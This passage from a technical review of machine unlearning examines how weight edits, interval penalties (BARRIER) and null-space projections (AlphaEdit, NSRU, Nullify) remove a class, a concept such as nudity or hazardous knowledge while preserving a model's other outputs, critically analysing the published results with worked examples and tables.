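All three edits lower the output at the forget input by 4 and leave it unchanged at the retained input. The last one is the earlier combined edit. Appending a larger constant, such as 10, gives an edit in between, because the same change in bias then needs an entry only a tenth as large.

With an exempt bias, the best Δb for a given ΔW is

Δb = [w<sub>f</sub>(d − ΔWμ) − w<sub>r</sub>ΔWν] / (w<sub>r</sub> + w<sub>f</sub>)

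where d is the average of the desired changes. When w<sub>r</sub> is much larger than w<sub>f</sub>, this is close to −ΔWν, and the bias cancels the implicit bias update at the retained mean.

ΔW now solves the original problem with a weighted average of the two means subtracted from every input and the corresponding average subtracted from every target. With a frozen bias, ΔW has to avoid the direction of ν, because any response to it moves the whole retained sample. A free bias can offset that shift, so when the retain weight is large, ΔW may respond to ν and mainly has to avoid the directions in which retained inputs vary.

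This constrains the edit less, but the bias cancels the shift exactly only for text whose mean activation equals the sample mean ν. For text with mean activation ν′, a shift of ΔW(ν′ − ν) remains. Adding the bias therefore makes the edit depend more on the sample having a representative mean.

### Inputs that nobody listed

Miksa and colleagues object that UCE holds the output fixed only for inputs chosen in advance, with no guarantee for other inputs. The objection applies to RMU and GROM too. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Nullify* that a soft penalty does not guarantee retention.

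For an affine layer, though, holding activations fixed on some inputs also holds them fixed on others. If an edit that doesn't change the bias preserves the layer's outputs for two inputs, it also preserves them for every weighted sum of those inputs. If the edit changes the bias, this holds for sums whose weights add up to 1. A diverse sample could therefore be enough even if it doesn't contain every input that matters, as long as it covers the directions in which those inputs lie.

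The MLP output matrix in Llama-3-8B, the model in GROM's WMDP test, takes inputs of 14,336 numbers. A retain sample of 10,000 token positions would therefore leave at least 4,336 directions in which the retain term has no effect and only the ridge penalty limits the edit. Positions within one text also resemble each other, so covering many directions takes many different texts. But if the matrix's outputs were held fixed in every direction, the matrix could not be edited. Bounds over whole regions and exact projections deal with this conflict in other ways.

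There is little direct evidence on sample size. GROM's sensitivity tests vary the retain weight, the ridge penalty and the strength of the push, but not the number of retained inputs. One of its experiments suggests that a modest sample can work. Batorski and colleagues removed 50 facts from two Llama models while holding the outputs for 1,000 others fixed. The models gave the forgotten answers 33% and 40% of the time before the edit and about 4% afterwards. Accuracy on separate neighbouring prompts stayed at 28% in one model and rose from 30% to 31% in the other. Those starting accuracies are low, so the test could miss some damage.

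The TOFU results are less encouraging. Model utility hardly changed, but it combines nine scores, and some rose while others fell. Three of the nine measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's own answer, one for each group of questions. When GROM removed 20 authors, these three scores changed as follows:

| Questions about | Original | After GROM |
|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.79 | 0.71 |
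| Real authors | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| General facts | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The retained inputs came from the invented authors, and the model lost more on questions about real authors and general facts, which were outside that sample. SimNPO had the opposite pattern, scoring 0.56 on retained authors, 0.78 on real authors and 0.83 on general facts.

The content of the retained sample may matter more than its size. On WMDP, Batorski and colleagues found retained inputs from WikiText essential for preserving MMLU accuracy, though accuracy still fell by 10 points with them. All three methods tested by Chen and colleagues kept more general knowledge with WikiText than with retained text on the forget set's subject. But when Li and colleagues used WikiText, their model lost knowledge of virology and computer security, and replacing WikiText with text on those subjects makes the hazardous knowledge harder to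 remove.

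## Can a penalty protect inputs that were never sampled?

A penalty on retained examples covers only the sampled activations and their weighted sums. Miksa and colleagues try to cover whole regions of activations, including points that no sampled example produces. Their method, BARRIER (Bounded Activation Regions for Robust Information Erasure), records the range over which activations vary and limits the worst change an edit could make within that range. They published the paper in May 2026 and later revised it, and some results differ between the two versions.

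The idea comes from continual learning, where one model learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Miksa and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tasks by intervals of activations and limits how much later training can change the network's behaviour inside them. In BARRIER, the retained knowledge takes the place of the earlier tasks.

### How BARRIER divides the drift

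The preparation happens once, before the edit, for each layer that the edit will change:

1. Run the forget set through the original network, collect the layer's inputs and compute their mean μ.
2. Subtract μ and apply a singular value decomposition (SVD). This finds directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the forget activations vary along them. Each direction has a singular value σ, and σ² is the sum of the squared coordinates along that direction.
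3. Keep the first k directions, with k between 16 and 64 in the main experiments. The others are the residual directions.
4. Along each of the k directions, find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forget activations. The range between them is the forget interval.
5. Find the lowest and highest values that any forget or retained example reaches along the same directions. If there are no retained examples, extend the forget interval by a fixed margin γ on each side instead.

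Let z be the coordinates of x − μ along the k directions and z<sub>r</sub> its coordinates along the residual ones. ΔW<sub>f</sub> and ΔW<sub>r</sub> are the matching parts of the weight change. The drift then has three parts:

drift(x) = (ΔWμ + Δb) + ΔW<sub>f</sub>z + ΔW<sub>r</sub>z<sub>r</sub>

Each part has its own penalty:

- L<sub>mean</sub> = ‖ΔWμ + Δb‖² is the squared length of the global shift.
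- L<sub>res</sub> = ‖ΔW<sub>r</sub>Σ<sub>r</sub>‖² covers the residual directions. Σ<sub>r</sub> contains their singular values, so a direction counts for more if the forget activations vary more along it.
- L<sub>low</sub> and L<sub>high</sub> limit the worst change in two protected regions, one below the forget intervals and one above them.

Training minimises the forgetting loss, usually random labelling, plus λ times the sum of these penalties.

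Only the two interval terms use retained activations. L<sub>mean</sub> is the squared average drift on the forget set, and L<sub>res</sub> is the squared drift that the residual directions cause, summed over the forget examples.

### An interval worked by hand

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose k is 2 and the forget interval starts at −1 along both directions. If the lowest observed value is −3 along the first direction and −2 along the second, the lower protected region is a rectangle, with the first coordinate between −3 and −1 and the second between −2 and −1.

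Let the layer have one output, with ΔW<sub>f</sub> = (0.5, −1). For the lowest possible change, combine the positive weight with the lowest first coordinate and the negative weight with the highest second coordinate. For the highest change, do the opposite:

- lowest: 0.5 × (−3) + (−1) × (−1) = −0.5
- highest: 0.5 × (−1) + (−1) × (−2) = 1.5

The output changes by between −0.5 and 1.5 at every point in the rectangle, including points where there are no examples. The penalty adds the squares of these two bounds, so L<sub>low</sub> = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. L<sub>high</sub> is computed the same way for the region above the forget intervals.

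The revised paper splits such a penalty into two terms. With c for the centre of the region, w for its widths and |ΔW<sub>f</sub>| for the weight change with all signs made positive,

L<sub>low</sub> = 2‖ΔW<sub>f</sub>c‖² + ½‖|ΔW<sub>f</sub>|w‖²

Here the centre is (−2, −1.5) and the widths are (2, 1). The centre term contributes 0.5 and the width term 2.

The centre term can be zero even when the edit is large. With ΔW<sub>f</sub> = (1.5, −2), the output at the centre does not change, but at the corners of the rectangle it changes by up to 2.5 in either direction. The width term for this edit is 12.5. If every width is positive, the width term is zero only when ΔW<sub>f</sub> is zero.

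### What the penalty guarantees

The two protected regions are a tiny part of the space. An activation is in the lower region only if all k of its coordinates lie below their forget intervals, and in the upper region only if all of them lie above. Each coordinate can be below, inside or above its interval, so k = 32 gives 3³² combinations, almost two quadrillion, and interval arithmetic covers two of them. Which two it covers depends partly on the signs of the SVD directions, which are arbitrary.

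The May version nevertheless assumes that every retained activation lies in the protected regions. It also assumes that the activations have bounded second moments, and then concludes

P(‖drift‖² > ε) ≤ K · L/ε

where L is the whole penalty and K is some large enough constant. This says that large drifts on retained inputs are rare when L is small. But the first assumption is unrealistic with 32 directions, and without a value for K nobody can calculate the probability.

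The revised version builds its bound from the width term alone, which avoids this problem. If the weighted sum of widths |ΔW<sub>f</sub>|w is small, ΔW<sub>f</sub>z must be small for any z of moderate size, whichever combination of regions it falls in. Adding the lengths of the three parts then limits the total drift. One way to write this with the penalties above is

‖drift(x)‖ ≤ √L<sub>mean</sub> + 2κ√(L<sub>low</sub> + L<sub>high</sub>) + ρ√L<sub>res</sub>

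κ is the largest value, over the k directions, of the size of the input's coordinate divided by the combined width of the lower and upper protected intervals. ρ is the length of the vector obtained by dividing each residual coordinate by its singular value.

A penalty can limit the drift of inputs that were never sampled. Computing κ and ρ for any new input gives a definite limit on its drift. The limit is loose if the input lies far outside the observed range or differs from the forget mean along a direction with a small singular value. It also applies only to a single layer receiving its original inputs, so shifts from earlier edited layers add to the drift.

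The same inequality puts a price on forgetting. An affine layer's drift is itself affine, so it can't be zero on both sides of the forget interval and large in between. If an edit moves a forget activation by d, the inequality implies

L<sub>mean</sub> + L<sub>res</sub> + L<sub>low</sub> + L<sub>high</sub> ≥ d²/(1 + 4κ² + ρ²)

At the forget mean, κ and ρ are both zero, so moving it by 4 incurs a penalty of at least 16. Miksa and colleagues accept a trade-off between erasing and protecting, and set the balance with λ. They call some weight changes a "low-cost corridor" because the centre term is zero for those changes, but the width term still penalises them.

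### A harmful edit with no global shift

The earlier example with two inputs can be used to test L<sub>mean</sub>. This test is an analysis of the formulas, not a finding of the paper. The forget mean is (3, 1) and the retain mean is (1, 3). If ΔW = (−1, 1) and Δb = 2, the drift at the forget mean is −3 + 1 + 2 = 0, so L<sub>mean</sub> is zero, but the drift at the retain mean is −1 + 3 + 2 = 4.

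One of the other terms must catch this. The retain mean differs from the forget mean by (−2, 2), so the direction that matters is (−1, 1). Suppose the forget activations vary mostly along (1, 1) and k is 1. The edit does not respond to (1, 1) at all, so both interval terms are zero. Only L<sub>res</sub> is left, and it equals 2σ², where σ is the singular value for the direction (−1, 1):

| Spread of 1,000 forget activations along (−1, 1) | σ² | L<sub>res</sub> | Squared drift at the retain mean |
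|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Standard deviation 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16 |

The residual term is therefore weak in exactly those directions along which the forget activations vary little, even if such a direction separates them from the retained ones. The drift bound still holds, but only because ρ is about 9 in the second row. If the forget activations did not vary along (−1, 1) at all, the penalty would be zero and the bound would be useless.

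This could easily happen in a classifier, because features clustered around their class mean may vary little along the directions that lead to other classes. A ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, so with k = 32 the residual term has to cover the other 480 directions.

The interval terms do better if (−1, 1) is among the k directions and the editor has retained examples. The protected interval then reaches at least as far as the retain mean, and L<sub>high</sub> is at least 16. Without them, the interval extends only by γ, so if γ were 0.1 and the forget activations hardly varied in that direction, the two interval terms would total about 0.04.

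Changing the sign of the bias gives the combined edit from the earlier example, which does what the editor wants at both means. The interval and residual penalties don't change because they depend only on ΔW. But L<sub>mean</sub> is now 16, so BARRIER's total penalty is 16 higher for the useful edit than for the harmful one.

Training would not choose the harmful edit, because the forgetting loss works against an edit that forgets nothing on average. But L<sub>mean</sub> directly restrains forgetting, and it protects retained inputs only to the extent that their mean is close to the forget mean. An editor with retained examples could instead compute L<sub>mean</sub> at the mean of those examples, which would make it 16 for the harmful edit and zero for the useful one.

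### Which protected layers have a bias?

The term Δb in L<sub>mean</sub> matters only where the layer has a bias. For image classifiers, Miksa and colleagues edit only the final layer, which has one bias per class in the networks they use, as it does in the classifiers Zheng and colleagues studied. In Stable Diffusion, they edit the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention. These have no bias terms in the standard code, so L<sub>mean</sub> reduces to ‖ΔWμ‖², the squared norm of the implicit bias update. For the key matrix, this penalty restricts a harmless change, since adding the same offset to every key doesn't change the attention weights.

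The other two models do have bias terms in the edited layers, at least in their usual implementations. In Flux, the edit applies to the feed-forward layers of four transformer blocks. In a DDPM, a small diffusion model that works directly on pixels, it applies to self-attention and to the layers that process the class label.

L<sub>mean</sub> penalizes bias changes and weight changes alike. BiasShift, which lowers the forgotten class's bias by 15, would add 225 to the penalty, and so would a weight change that lowered that class's score by 15 at the forget mean. The term therefore doesn't move the suppression from the bias into the weights, whereas the remedies of Zheng and colleagues do.

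### Results for classifiers

On Tiny-ImageNet, Miksa and colleagues used BARRIER to remove one class from a vision transformer. Accuracy on that class fell to 0.00%, while accuracy on test images of the other classes went from 90.24% to 90.29%. The edited model's accuracy on the other classes was therefore closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, which is about four points lower.

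These are the results for one class of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on retained training images | Test accuracy | Share of parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00% | 100.00% | 92.47% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09% | 38.92% | 38.18% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0.09% | 99.93% | 94.56% | 50% |
| BARRIER | 0.00% | 97.72% | 92.26% | 0.05% |

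BARRIER forgets the class completely and keeps most of the rest, though SalUn keeps a little more. The 0.05% is the size of the final layer. The features are unchanged, so a linear probe would recover the forgotten class as well as before. As with BiasShift, the accuracy figures don't show this.

Editing more of the network was harder. In the May version, when BARRIER was applied to the last block of convolutional layers as well as the final layer, accuracy on the retained images was only 70.0%. Including two more blocks raised accuracy to 88.5%, but the model then recognised 15.3% of the images it should have forgotten. Miksa and colleagues chose to edit only the final layer.

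When the forget set is a random selection of training images instead of a class, BARRIER hardly forgets anything. These are the error rates:

| Dataset and share removed | Retrained, forget set | BARRIER, forget set | BARRIER, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 5.24% | 0.53% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 7.91% | 0.56% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 26.47% | 2.80% | 2.49% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 32.69% | 2.50% | 2.49% |

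The edited model's error rate is almost the same on images it should have forgotten as on images it should have kept. This is expected, because the forget set is a random tenth of the data. Its mean activation is nearly the same as that of the rest, and its activations vary along the same directions, so the penalties protect it too. Several other methods did equally badly, but SalUn's error rate on CIFAR-100 was 27.53%, close to the retrained model's 26.17%.

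The May version interprets some of these results too favourably. It attributes BARRIER's high test accuracy on CIFAR-100 (76.18%, against 74.13% for the retrained model) to a regularising effect of the intervals. A simpler explanation is that the model still benefits from the tenth of the data it was supposed to forget. The May version also presents a membership-inference score of 5.96% as strong privacy protection, although the retrained model scored 51.00%. The revised version says that the score should be close to the retrained model's, and by that standard 5.96% is a poor result.

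### Removing nudity from image generators

For this task, Miksa and colleagues trained each generator to respond to "a photo of a nude person" as it would to a prompt for a clothed person, using 800 images of each kind from the original model. They then ran 4,703 prompts known for producing inappropriate images and counted nudity with an automatic detector. They used FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions to measure the effect on other images.

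| Generator | Version | Detections | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Original | 743 | 14.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | BARRIER | 17 | 16.61 |
| Flux | Original | 605 | 21.32 |
| Flux | BARRIER | 171 | 31.11 |
| Flux | EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 |

On Stable Diffusion, the May version of BARRIER edited a single attention block and left 18 detections, with an FID of 14.37. Every other method in that version's comparison left at least 111. The revision edits all the cross-attention layers and left 17 detections, but image quality suffered more. The two runs also used different values of λ.

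On Flux, BARRIER worsened the FID considerably. EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for models of this type, left 28 more detections than BARRIER but barely changed the FID. UCE's result was about the same as BARRIER's.

Miksa and colleagues read FID together with CLIP scores and sample images because FID registers any overall change in appearance. FID is the squared distance between the average features of two sets of images, plus a term for the difference in how the features vary. So if an edit made every picture slightly darker, FID could rise even though each picture still showed the right things.

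The rise on Flux is still harmful, because the captions in this test are ordinary ones and the model should keep its behavior on them. The May version, with nearly the same FID (31.30), also reports that the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 25.68, so the damage went beyond style and the images matched their captions less well.

A higher FID also doesn't demonstrate a global shift in the edited layers, because many layers and denoising steps lie between the edit and the finished images that FID compares. Reporting the two parts of FID separately would at least show whether the images had moved together. Measuring a global shift in the layers themselves would require recording their drift on harmless prompts and computing its average.

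Miksa and colleagues also report strong robustness against attacks that try to recover erased content.

BARRIER did worse at removing single classes from Stable Diffusion. Across ten classes of objects and animals, an average of 79.60% of images generated for the forgotten class no longer showed it, but the figure for chain saws was only 33%. SalUn averaged 99.82% and had a much lower FID (1.22 against BARRIER's 9.14). SalUn also trained on retained examples, which BARRIER did not do here. According to the revised paper, the activations in this setting are furthest from the idealised geometry behind its theory.

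### The 14% figures for other methods

BARRIER looks far better than its competitors in one comparison, where the task is to remove aeroplanes from a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10. Its retention is 98.62%, while SalUn and three versions of SEMU have between 14.22% and 14.87%. The revised paper defines retention as the share of images generated for the nine retained classes that an external classifier labels correctly.

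The low figures come from *SEMU* (Sendera, Struski and colleagues, 2025), which limits each layer's edit to the directions in which the gradient of the forgetting loss is largest. Its table labels them "TA", for "Task Accuracy". *SEMU* defines TA as test-set accuracy for classifiers but doesn't define it for image generators. The May version of *BARRIER* copied the figures as test accuracy, and the revised version calls them retain accuracy.

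Sendera and colleagues seem to have measured TA differently from BARRIER. If their 14% meant the same as BARRIER's 98.62%, these models would be little better than guessing among nine classes, which gives 11%. That is hard to believe, because SalUn's FID on the remaining classes is 11.21, better than the retrained model's 11.69. FID alone can't rule out low accuracy, since a model could draw good cats when asked for dogs. But all four TA figures are also within one percentage point of each other, although the SEMU versions range from using no retained data to using all of it.

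The 84-point gap is therefore not evidence that BARRIER retains more. The two teams share members, so it should be easy to run one classifier on images from all the models. Until someone does, the FIDs are the safer comparison. BARRIER's FID is 12.02, slightly worse than SalUn's and better than SEMU's best of 13.93.

### Which parts of the penalty matter?

Miksa and colleagues ran most of their ablations, which remove or replace parts of a method, on the same aeroplane task. Forgetting here means the share of images generated for "aeroplane" that the classifier does not recognise as one:

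| Variant | Forgetting | Retention | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.20% | 98.62% | 12.02 |
| Without the interval terms | 99.00% | 99.40% | 17.76 |
| Without the SVD projection | 98.00% | 92.70% | 22.47 |

Without the projection, the interval terms apply to all directions, and both retention and image quality get worse. Without the interval terms, only L<sub>mean</sub> and L<sub>res</sub> remain, yet forgetting and retention are both higher than with the full method. The interval terms seem to improve only FID, and even that improvement may not be due to them, since the full method also forgets less and a weaker edit would normally damage the images less.

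L<sub>mean</sub> and L<sub>res</sub> protect the other classes well even though both measure drift on the forget set. This is probably because aeroplanes and other subjects produce similar activations in the layers concerned, so limiting the drift for one also limits it for the rest. The two terms might do much worse in a classifier's final layer, where training has separated the classes.

Another test used the two terms of the interval penalty separately. With the centre term alone, forgetting was 98.3% but retention fell to 70.8%, and no tested value of λ prevented this. With the width term alone, forgetting was 98.6% and retention was 99.3%. This agrees with the theory, since a large edit can make the centre term zero but not the width term.

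The exact widths did not matter. Giving every direction the same width left retention at 99.4% and changed forgetting from 97.6% to 97.7%, well within the variation between runs. With equal widths, the width term depends only on how much the weights change along the k directions and no longer on where the retained activations lie, so it works much like an ordinary penalty on the size of ΔW. Such a penalty also protects unsampled inputs, because a small ΔW can't shift the output much for any input of moderate size. Comparing the method directly with a plain penalty would show what the intervals add. In GROM's sweep on a language model, a ridge penalty without a retain term did not prevent collapse, though a stronger one might have.

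The retained examples make some difference. In the May version, BARRIER had 90.08% forgetting, 99.10% retention and an FID of 18.39 without them. Adding them improved forgetting by 5 points and FID by 6, while retention stayed about the same. Miksa and colleagues also found that a tenth of the data was enough to estimate the intervals for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion. But they judged this by counting nudity detections, which measures forgetting, so the test doesn't show that a small sample is enough to protect retained images.

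None of these ablations isolates the penalty on the global shift. The variant without interval terms keeps both L<sub>mean</sub> and L<sub>res</sub>, so its high retention could come from either. Two further runs would help: one with only L<sub>mean</sub> removed, and one with L<sub>mean</sub> computed at the retained mean instead of the forget mean.

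## Can an edit be confined to directions that retained inputs do not use?

A penalty on retained activations competes with the forgetting loss, so a strong enough forgetting loss can outweigh it. A null-space constraint avoids this competition by excluding some edits altogether. The editor applies it to one affine layer at a time:

1. Run the retained examples through the unedited network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X.
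2. Compute an SVD of X and keep the directions that account for most of the inputs' squared length. These directions are the columns of U, and they span the retained subspace.
3. Build the projector P = I − UUᵀ. It removes the part of an input that lies in the retained subspace and leaves the rest.
4. Take the update M that the forgetting method proposes, and apply ΔW = MP instead.

If x lies in the retained subspace, then Px is zero, so ΔWx is zero however large M is.

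In the earlier example, with the retained input (1, 3) and the forget input (3, 1), P has the rows (0.9, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.1). Gradient descent on the forget input gives the edit (−1.2, −0.4), which lowers the forget output by 4 and the retained output by 2.4. Multiplying this edit by P gives (−0.96, 0.32), which lowers the forget output by 2.56 and does not change the retained output. Scaling it up to lower the forget output by the full 4 gives (−1.5, 0.5), the same as the earlier edit with the bias frozen.

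### How centring lets the mean escape

People often subtract the mean from a set of vectors before finding its main directions, as ordinary principal component analysis does. Doing this when building a null-space constraint can allow the shift that the constraint is meant to prevent.

If the retained inputs are (1, 3) and (1, 5), their mean is (1, 4). Subtracting it leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the only protected direction is (0, 1). The edit ΔW = (−1, 0) maps that direction to zero, so it satisfies the constraint. But it lowers the output for both retained inputs by 1, which is a pure global shift.

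Without centring, the two inputs span the whole plane. No direction is left over, and the constraint forbids every weight edit.

The drift formula explains the difference. With ν as the retained mean, the drift is (ΔWν + Δb) + ΔW(x − ν). Centred directions control only the last term, so the editor must deal with the bracket separately, and there are two ways to do it:

- Freeze the bias and protect the direction of ν as well. Together, ν and the centred inputs span the same subspace as the raw inputs, so this is equivalent to not centring.
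- Let the bias change and set Δb = −ΔWν. In the example, Δb = 1 cancels the shift. The edit then changes neither retained output, and the output for a forget input at (3, 1) falls by 2.

The second option also follows from appending the constant 1 to every input, as in the ridge calculation. The retained inputs become (1, 3, 1) and (1, 5, 1), and the only direction at right angles to both is (−1, 0, 1), which corresponds to ΔW = (−1, 0) and Δb = 1. Changing the bias as well as the weights makes an edit possible where changing the weights alone did not, but it protects fewer unsampled inputs. For example, a weight-only edit that preserves the output for (1, 3) also preserves it for (2, 6), whereas this edit changes the output for (2, 6) by −1.

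The three methods below use raw activations and change no bias terms, so none leaves the mean unprotected in this way. They differ in how much of the retained subspace they protect.

### AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) brought the constraint from continual learning to fact editing in language models. The method edits the output matrices of a few MLPs. The input to each matrix encodes a subject and a relation ("Lower Assam is located in"), and the output encodes the answer.

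The method estimates which inputs to protect by collecting activations for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, which form the columns of a matrix X. Decomposing such a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so the method uses the smaller matrix XXᵀ, called the non-central covariance because the mean has not been subtracted. XXᵀ has the same left null space as X. If vᵀXXᵀ is zero, then so is vᵀXXᵀv, the squared length of Xᵀv, so v must be at right angles to every column of X. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero.

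AlphaEdit then solves for the edit in closed form. With ΔW restricted to the form MP, it minimises

‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖² + ‖ΔW‖² + ‖ΔWK<sub>p</sub>‖²

where K holds the inputs for the new facts, V the desired outputs, and K<sub>p</sub> the inputs for facts changed in earlier rounds. The Wikipedia facts have a hard constraint, but the earlier edits have only a penalty.

Fang and colleagues tested this by editing 2,000 false facts into models, 100 at a time. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects on which it still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. MEMIT, the method that AlphaEdit modifies, protects the same Wikipedia facts with a penalty instead of a projection.

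| Model | Efficacy, MEMIT | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Specificity, unedited | Specificity, MEMIT | Specificity, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.65% | 98.90% | 89.48% | 51.56% | 67.88% |
| GPT-J | 98.55% | 99.75% | 83.11% | 63.64% | 75.48% |
| GPT2-XL | 94.70% | 99.50% | 78.53% | 60.50% | 66.39% |

The projection helps on both counts in all three models. But specificity still falls by 8 to 22 points, so the edits affect related facts. The proof covers inputs in the protected subspace, and the inputs for these related subjects evidently lie partly outside it.

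Fang and colleagues also recorded hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after the 2,000 edits. They plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. With AlphaEdit, the points from before and after the edits covered nearly the same area in all three models, whereas with the other methods the two groups moved apart. Three kinds of measurement on the plots gave the same result: the overlap between the two distributions along each axis, the largest gap between the groups, and the number of later points that fell within the usual range of the earlier ones.

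The t-SNE plots are good evidence that AlphaEdit shifts activations less than the alternatives, but they can't show how much less, because t-SNE distorts distances. The distributions before and after an edit can also overlap even when the activations for individual prompts have moved. The distance between the mean activations before and after the edit, computed in the original activation space, would measure the global shift directly.

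### A projected adapter for unlearning

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, use the same constraint for forgetting. Their method, NSRU, builds on LoRA, whose low-rank change is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. NSRU inserts the projector on the input side:

ΔW = s · BAP

where s is a fixed scale. Every input passes through P before it reaches A, so the gradient for A also contains only the unprotected part of the input. Training can therefore proceed as usual, with no need to correct each step.

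The loss has three terms. The first trains the model to answer each forget question with a refusal that another language model wrote in advance. The second applies gradient ascent to the original answer, and the third is ordinary training on retained examples. Ju and colleagues adapt the four attention matrices in each of the last 16 layers.

These are their results for forgetting 10 TOFU authors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score for retained answers measures how much of the correct wording appears in the model's answer:

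| Model | Extraction strength | Retained answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.096 |
| NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| NSRU without the projection | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| NSRU without the retain loss | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.000 |

The projection raises the score for retained answers by 6 points, but the retain loss matters far more. Without it, the model's utility fell to zero even with the projection in place.

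The unlearned model also doesn't closely match a retrained one on the forgotten material. A statistical test for whether the two models' scores come from the same distribution gave a p-value of about one in a million. This is unsurprising, since the method trains the model to refuse, while a retrained model would guess.

On WMDP, NSRU reduced Zephyr's accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3% in biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% in cybersecurity. MMLU accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.5% after unlearning biology and to 57.5% after unlearning cybersecurity. Accuracy on harmless subjects close to the forgotten one fell by 1 point for biology and 3 points for cybersecurity.

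Ju and colleagues compare this with an RMU model whose MMLU accuracy had dropped to 23%, which is no better than guessing. This is unusually bad for RMU. In tests by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, RMU kept Zephyr's MMLU accuracy at about 57% while its biology accuracy fell to about 29%. NSRU is only slightly better than RMU was in those tests.

### A run-time vector that avoids retained directions

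Nullify, the method of Zhai and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and adds a vector while the model reads the prompt. Let h be the activation at the last token of the prompt. At each of ten layers, the method computes

v = α · CPh

and adds v to the residual stream at every position of the prompt. P is again a projector that removes retained directions, C is a fitted matrix, and α is the strength. If h lies in the retained subspace, v is zero and the prompt passes through unchanged.

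C should map the projected activations of forget questions to the same target vector r. To find r, Zhai and colleagues run each forget question through the model twice, once followed by its memorised answer and once followed by a phrase such as "I don't know", and take the difference between the two average activations. Ridge regression finds the C that best fits this mapping, and setting α = −2 then pushes the model away from answering.

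Nullify adds roughly the same vector on every forget question, much as a change to a bias would, but the projector makes this addition depend on the input.

When unlearning 10 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, Nullify scored 0.96 for similarity to the retrained model, where 1 is ideal, and kept model utility at the original 0.62. SimNPO scored 0.99 for similarity, but its model utility was 0.58. On MUSE News, Nullify reduced the model's score for knowledge of the forget set from 0.63 to 0.27 (retraining gives 0.33), and its score for knowledge of the retain set only from 0.54 to 0.51.

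The edit still affects retained inputs, although Zhai and colleagues describe the retained activations as essentially unaffected. The probability of the correct retained answers fell from 0.99 to 0.86, though the wording of retained answers stayed close to the original, with a score of 0.95 against 0.98. The effect was larger on Qwen3-8B, where the wording score fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

Nullify's ablation is more informative than NSRU's because Nullify has no retain loss. Without the projector, utility was 0.36 at the best strength the researchers found and 0.01 at α = −1, so the projection preserves the model's utility in this method.

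One likely reason it did so here and not in NSRU is where the sampled activations come from. Both methods sample one vector per example. Nullify samples the activation at the last prompt token, which is the only activation its matrix receives at run time. NSRU samples the last token of the prompt for TOFU and the last token of the whole text for WMDP, but its adapter acts on every token, so most of the inputs it changes come from positions that were not sampled.

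A sample of last-token activations misses the activation at the first position, which is the same for all texts that begin with the same marker. Adding that one vector to the sample would protect it in each edited layer, as long as the rule for choosing U keeps its direction.

NSRU's training also includes gradient ascent, which can make BA very large, whereas Nullify's ridge penalty keeps C small.

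### How many directions to protect

Retained activations usually have at least a small component in almost every direction. If the editor protected them all, no edit would be possible, so each method has a rule for what to ignore:

| Method | Retained sample | Directions the edit may use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100,000 Wikipedia facts | Those with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 |
| NSRU | One vector per retained example | All but the leading directions that hold 90% of the squared length (at most 128) |
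| Nullify | One vector per retained question or general prompt | The 75% with the smallest eigenvalues |

The effect of AlphaEdit's eigenvalue threshold of 0.01 depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation would quadruple the eigenvalues, so the same threshold may be strict in one model and loose in another.

NSRU's rule leaves about 10% of a typical input's squared length unprotected, which is about 32% of its length (the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32). An adapter with large weights can do a lot of damage through this unprotected part.

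Ju and colleagues rightly chose uncentred activations, because the adapter acts on raw ones. But if a few coordinates are always very large, the mean alone might account for over 90% of the activations' squared length. The 90% rule would then stop after a single direction, close to the mean. The edit could barely shift all the sampled inputs together, but it could still change each one differently. In that case, it would be better to protect the mean separately and apply the 90% threshold to what remains after centring.

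NSRU protects at most 128 of the 4,096 input directions in these layers, which leaves at least 3,968 open to the edit. In their analysis, Ju and colleagues claim only that the edit has a small effect on inputs close to the retained subspace. For other inputs, they rely on the retain loss. As they increased the weight of this loss, the score for retained answers rose from 0.86 to 0.98, with the projection in place throughout.

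Zhai and colleagues tested their rule by varying the share of directions left free for the edit from 40% to 90%. Utility stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, so protecting a tenth of the directions worked about as well as protecting more than half. They take this as evidence that utility is preserved by the projection rather than by careful tuning. Activations from the retained prompts probably occupy few directions at the last token. However, part of the utility score comes from the retain split, which also supplied activations for the projector, so the test isn't entirely on unseen prompts.

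### When forget and retained inputs overlap

The constrained edit can only act on the part of a forget input that lies outside the retained subspace. If that part is small, the edit has to be large. For example, if that part has length 0.1, moving the output by 4 requires a ΔW of length 40. The output for a new retained input with a component of 0.05 in the same direction would then move by 2. If the forget input lies entirely inside the subspace, the edit can't change its output.

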